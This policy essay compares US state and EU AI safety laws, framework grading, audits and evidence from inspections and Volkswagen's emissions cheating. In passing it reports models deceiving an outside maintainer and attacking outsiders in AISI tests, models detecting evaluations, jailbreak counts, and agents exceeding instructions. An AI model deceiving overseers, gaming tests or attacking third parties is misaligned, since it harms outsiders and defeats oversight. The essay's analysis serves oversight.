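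New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copied most of this. Earlier drafts also required outside audits, but the final version dropped them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Of the three states, only Illinois requires outside audits, under its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

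The EU AI Act sets separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The high-risk duties were originally due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2, 2027 for most systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

| Rule | Applies from | Procedures | Test results | Reports of harm |
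| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it | Summarize the company's own assessments | Within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | As in California | As in California | Within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | As in California, plus a yearly outside audit | As in California | Within 72 hours |
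| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks | Test the model, including by red-teaming | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028, under the proposed delay | Run a quality-management system | Test against thresholds the developer sets in advance | Usually within 15 days |

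A developer could comply with any of the three state laws and still release an unsafe model, because none of them sets a level of risk above which a company must hold a model back. When California's bill was before the legislature, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A company whose framework allowed a dangerous release would comply with the law if it described the danger honestly.

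Illinois's auditors will not necessarily prevent this. They have to report whether the company substantially complied and how good its internal controls are, but they don't have to test a model. The section they audit also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a thorough auditor could examine whether the company's safety claims are true. The law doesn't specify how thorough an auditor has to be.

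The EU rules come closer to regulating outcomes. A company that knew its general-purpose model posed a serious risk and did nothing to reduce it would break the law. The Commission can also test such a model itself and order the company to withdraw it. But a company could run the required tests in good faith, miss the danger and release the model legally. For high-risk systems, the developer chooses the thresholds and in most cases checks its own compliance.

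The penalties also differ. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company the framework rules cover. New York and Illinois can fine companies up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to the RAISE Act and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

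The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments to safety procedures. In September 2026 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check. A company could meet all of these deadlines and still release an unsafe model.

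### What the incident reports would miss

Of these laws' requirements, reports of harm are the most likely to produce a record of real-world outcomes. But the three states define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The term covers theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of a model, if it leads to death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophe. The only incident that counts without actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must materially raise the risk of catastrophe and occur outside a test designed to provoke it.

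Mythos 5's attack on a real software project during AISI's July test would probably not qualify, because nobody was hurt and the model deceived an outside maintainer rather than Anthropic. California's traffic regulator, by contrast, restricted Waymo after its cars drove into closed lanes without hitting anyone. Near misses are much more common than catastrophes, so a regulator learns faster by collecting reports of them.

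The public will see little of what companies report. All three states exempt the reports from public records laws and plan to publish yearly summaries without names, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The laws also don't require companies to say how much people use their models. Without that figure, nobody can calculate an incident rate. Researchers have the same problem with every robotaxi company except Waymo.

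### Grading the frameworks

Companies can now be fined for breaking their own safety frameworks, so what they promise in them matters. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

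The benchmark is deliberately demanding, so a low score doesn't mean that a company does nothing. Some of the gaps are serious, though. Almost no company committed to looking for previously unidentified kinds of risk. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many wrote that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, which makes it nearly impossible to show that they broke a promise.

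The state laws could make this vagueness worse, because a company can be fined for not pausing at a precise threshold if it promised to, but if it only promised to consider its options, it is hard to prove that it broke the promise. However, companies must now publish a justification within 30 days when they materially change a framework. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without a clear explanation, so this requirement should at least make such changes easier to see.

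The grades measure companies' written frameworks rather than their practices. For example, xAI promised to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A company with excellent practices and a short framework would score badly. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, another rating project that also considers research and other evidence, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The study discloses that SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

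Nobody seems to have tested whether companies with better frameworks have safer models. Stelling and colleagues assume a link when they estimate how much safety companies could gain by improving. A rough check is possible for four companies, using FAR.AI's July 2026 test of their flagship models against 1,000 randomly assembled attacks:

| Company | Framework score | Universal jailbreaks found |
| --- | --- | --- |
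| Anthropic | 34% | 0 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 18 |
| xAI | 16% | 63 |

The order matches perfectly, but with four companies, two of them tied at zero, this would happen by chance one time in 12. A company with a large safety staff may also produce both a better document and better safeguards, in which case improving the document alone would change nothing. The match does not hold for other kinds of behavior. In AISI's simulated scenarios, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack outsiders in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, although the two companies' scores differ by one point.

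### Audits that go beyond the documents

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that would examine more than compliance. Auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims using non-public information, such as training records, the inner workings of models and interviews with staff. They would look at the whole company, including how it uses AI internally, because a model can do harm before its release.

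Suppose a company claims it monitors the AI agents working on its code. An auditor who checks only compliance could confirm that the company has a monitoring policy, that someone senior is responsible for it and that staff switched the monitor on. Under the proposal, an auditor could also read the logs. The auditor could also design a test, as METR's researcher did at Anthropic, instead of approving one the company had picked.

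The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. They want the most advanced developers to reach the second level soon, which would give auditors more access and rely less on the company's word. The top two levels are not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about something important only at the highest level, so for now every audit depends partly on the company's honesty.

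Auditors would also state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse when one of them stopped being true, for example because the company had changed the model. Automated monitoring would watch the parts that change fastest. This addresses a weakness of the yearly Illinois audit, which could describe models that the company has already replaced.

Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". They recommend a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States. Several of them work for organizations that assess AI companies and could gain from a law requiring audits, which is a reason to look for independent evidence that audits work. Their proposal includes no such evidence from AI.

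There is good evidence that what auditors report depends partly on who pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the real ones were higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

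Illinois forbids a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

### What inspections and planning rules achieved

The strongest evidence that safety enforcement works comes from California, where the state's safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more. The researchers found no sign that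 inspected firms lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close.

Random selection rules out the most obvious objection, that careful employers are inspected more and also have fewer injuries. But the inspectors visited workplaces, looked at the machines and could order employers to fix them, so the result supports inspections directly and document requirements only indirectly.

California requires employers to have a written program for preventing injuries. RAND's *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (Mendeloff et al., 2012) found that inspectors who cited a firm under this rule usually did so only because it lacked the document, and it found no drop in injuries after those citations. When inspectors cited a firm for failing to do what a program requires, such as training workers or investigating accidents, its injury rate fell by more than 20% over the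 next two years. Inspectors issued these citations in only about 5% of inspections. The firms were not chosen at random, and a firm with an unusually bad year tends to improve anyway, so the 20% is less certain than the 9.4%.

Planning requirements can have an effect even when nobody has to carry out the plan. Fourteen states adopted such requirements in the early 1990s, including Massachusetts, whose law on toxic chemicals Coglianese and Lazer discussed. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear, 2007) followed about 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared changes in these states with changes elsewhere. Plants that had to plan cut their toxic releases by roughly 30% more than the others. The effect lasted about six years, perhaps because by then the plants had found the changes that were cheap or saved money.

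This is evidence that a management rule changed outcomes, but it is weaker than the inspection study because states that adopted planning laws may have differed from the rest in other ways, and the plants reported their own releases. The result also fits Coglianese and Lazer's theory that planning works when firms discover improvements they would want to make anyway. An AI company may find some of these, since a jailbreak that embarrasses it is worth fixing. But a company that finds its best model too dangerous to release could lose a great deal of money by acting on that finding.

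It will be hard to run similar studies on AI laws. Levine and his colleagues needed 818 workplaces to detect a 9.4% drop in injuries, which are common. Only about a dozen companies publish frontier frameworks, and the laws aim to prevent harm that involves more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

### Volkswagen: passing the test and failing on the road

If procedures are weak evidence, a regulator might prefer to require a result. Volkswagen's diesel cars show how this can fail. US law limited nitrogen oxide emissions from cars. Manufacturers proved compliance by running cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds, and Volkswagen's cars passed this test.

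In the spring of 2013, engineers at West Virginia University fitted diesel cars with portable testing equipment and drove them on ordinary roads. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency explained that software in the Volkswagens detected tests from the position of the steering wheel, the speed and other signals, and ran the full emission controls only during those tests. Volkswagen had installed such software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

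A car with this software was practically certain to pass the laboratory test, so a pass was almost no evidence of whether a car was clean or cheating (a likelihood ratio of about 1). AI evaluators face the same problem when a model detects a test and behaves differently, though the model may have learned to do this without anyone intending it.

The Volkswagen case doesn't show that process evidence would have been better, because the procedural rule failed along with the test. When manufacturers applied for approval, they also had to list any software that altered the emission controls, and Volkswagen left this software off its list. The cheating came to light when emissions were measured in conditions that the software did not identify as a test. The EU began requiring road tests for new car models in 2017.

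### When harm is rare or irreversible

The case for procedural rules is strongest where regulators can't safely wait for results. If a model helps someone start a pandemic, fining the developer afterwards won't undo it, and the company may not have enough money to compensate the victims. Stelling and colleagues add that aviation and other industries developed their safety practices by learning from accidents, which may not be possible when a single accident has global effects.

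A clean record would also take too long to mean much. Suppose that each of 12 companies had a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, which nearly everyone would consider far too high. The chance that they would get through ten years without one is

0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 30%

A regulator who judged the companies only by whether a catastrophe had occurred would quite likely see nothing wrong for a decade. Required procedures give the regulator something to check in the meantime, and they can also expose the worst companies. When Stelling and colleagues did their grading, six companies had not published the frameworks they had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

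Critics reply that such rules reward paperwork. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) uses organizational theory to describe two ways this can happen. A company may adopt a policy and not follow it, or follow it faithfully although it doesn't achieve its purpose. In the second case, red-teaming can become a formality that takes time testers need for finding real problems. Companies also have a reason to keep bad red-teaming results quiet, since publishing them hurts their reputation.

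An audit like Illinois's can catch a company that doesn't follow its policy, but it is much less likely to reveal that a policy doesn't work, because a company that follows an ineffective policy would pass. Telling whether a policy works requires evidence about how the models behave. The studies of workplaces and factories suggest why this was easier in older industries. Injuries and toxic releases happen often, so managers could see whether their plans were working and regulators could see which plans to copy.

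AI companies have frequent events to learn from, such as jailbreaks, agents that exceed their instructions, and attacks that a monitor should have caught. State laws mostly don't require companies to report these. If they did, and if auditors recorded their opinion of each company's controls before outsiders tested its models, regulators could check within a few years whether the companies that auditors rated highly did better.
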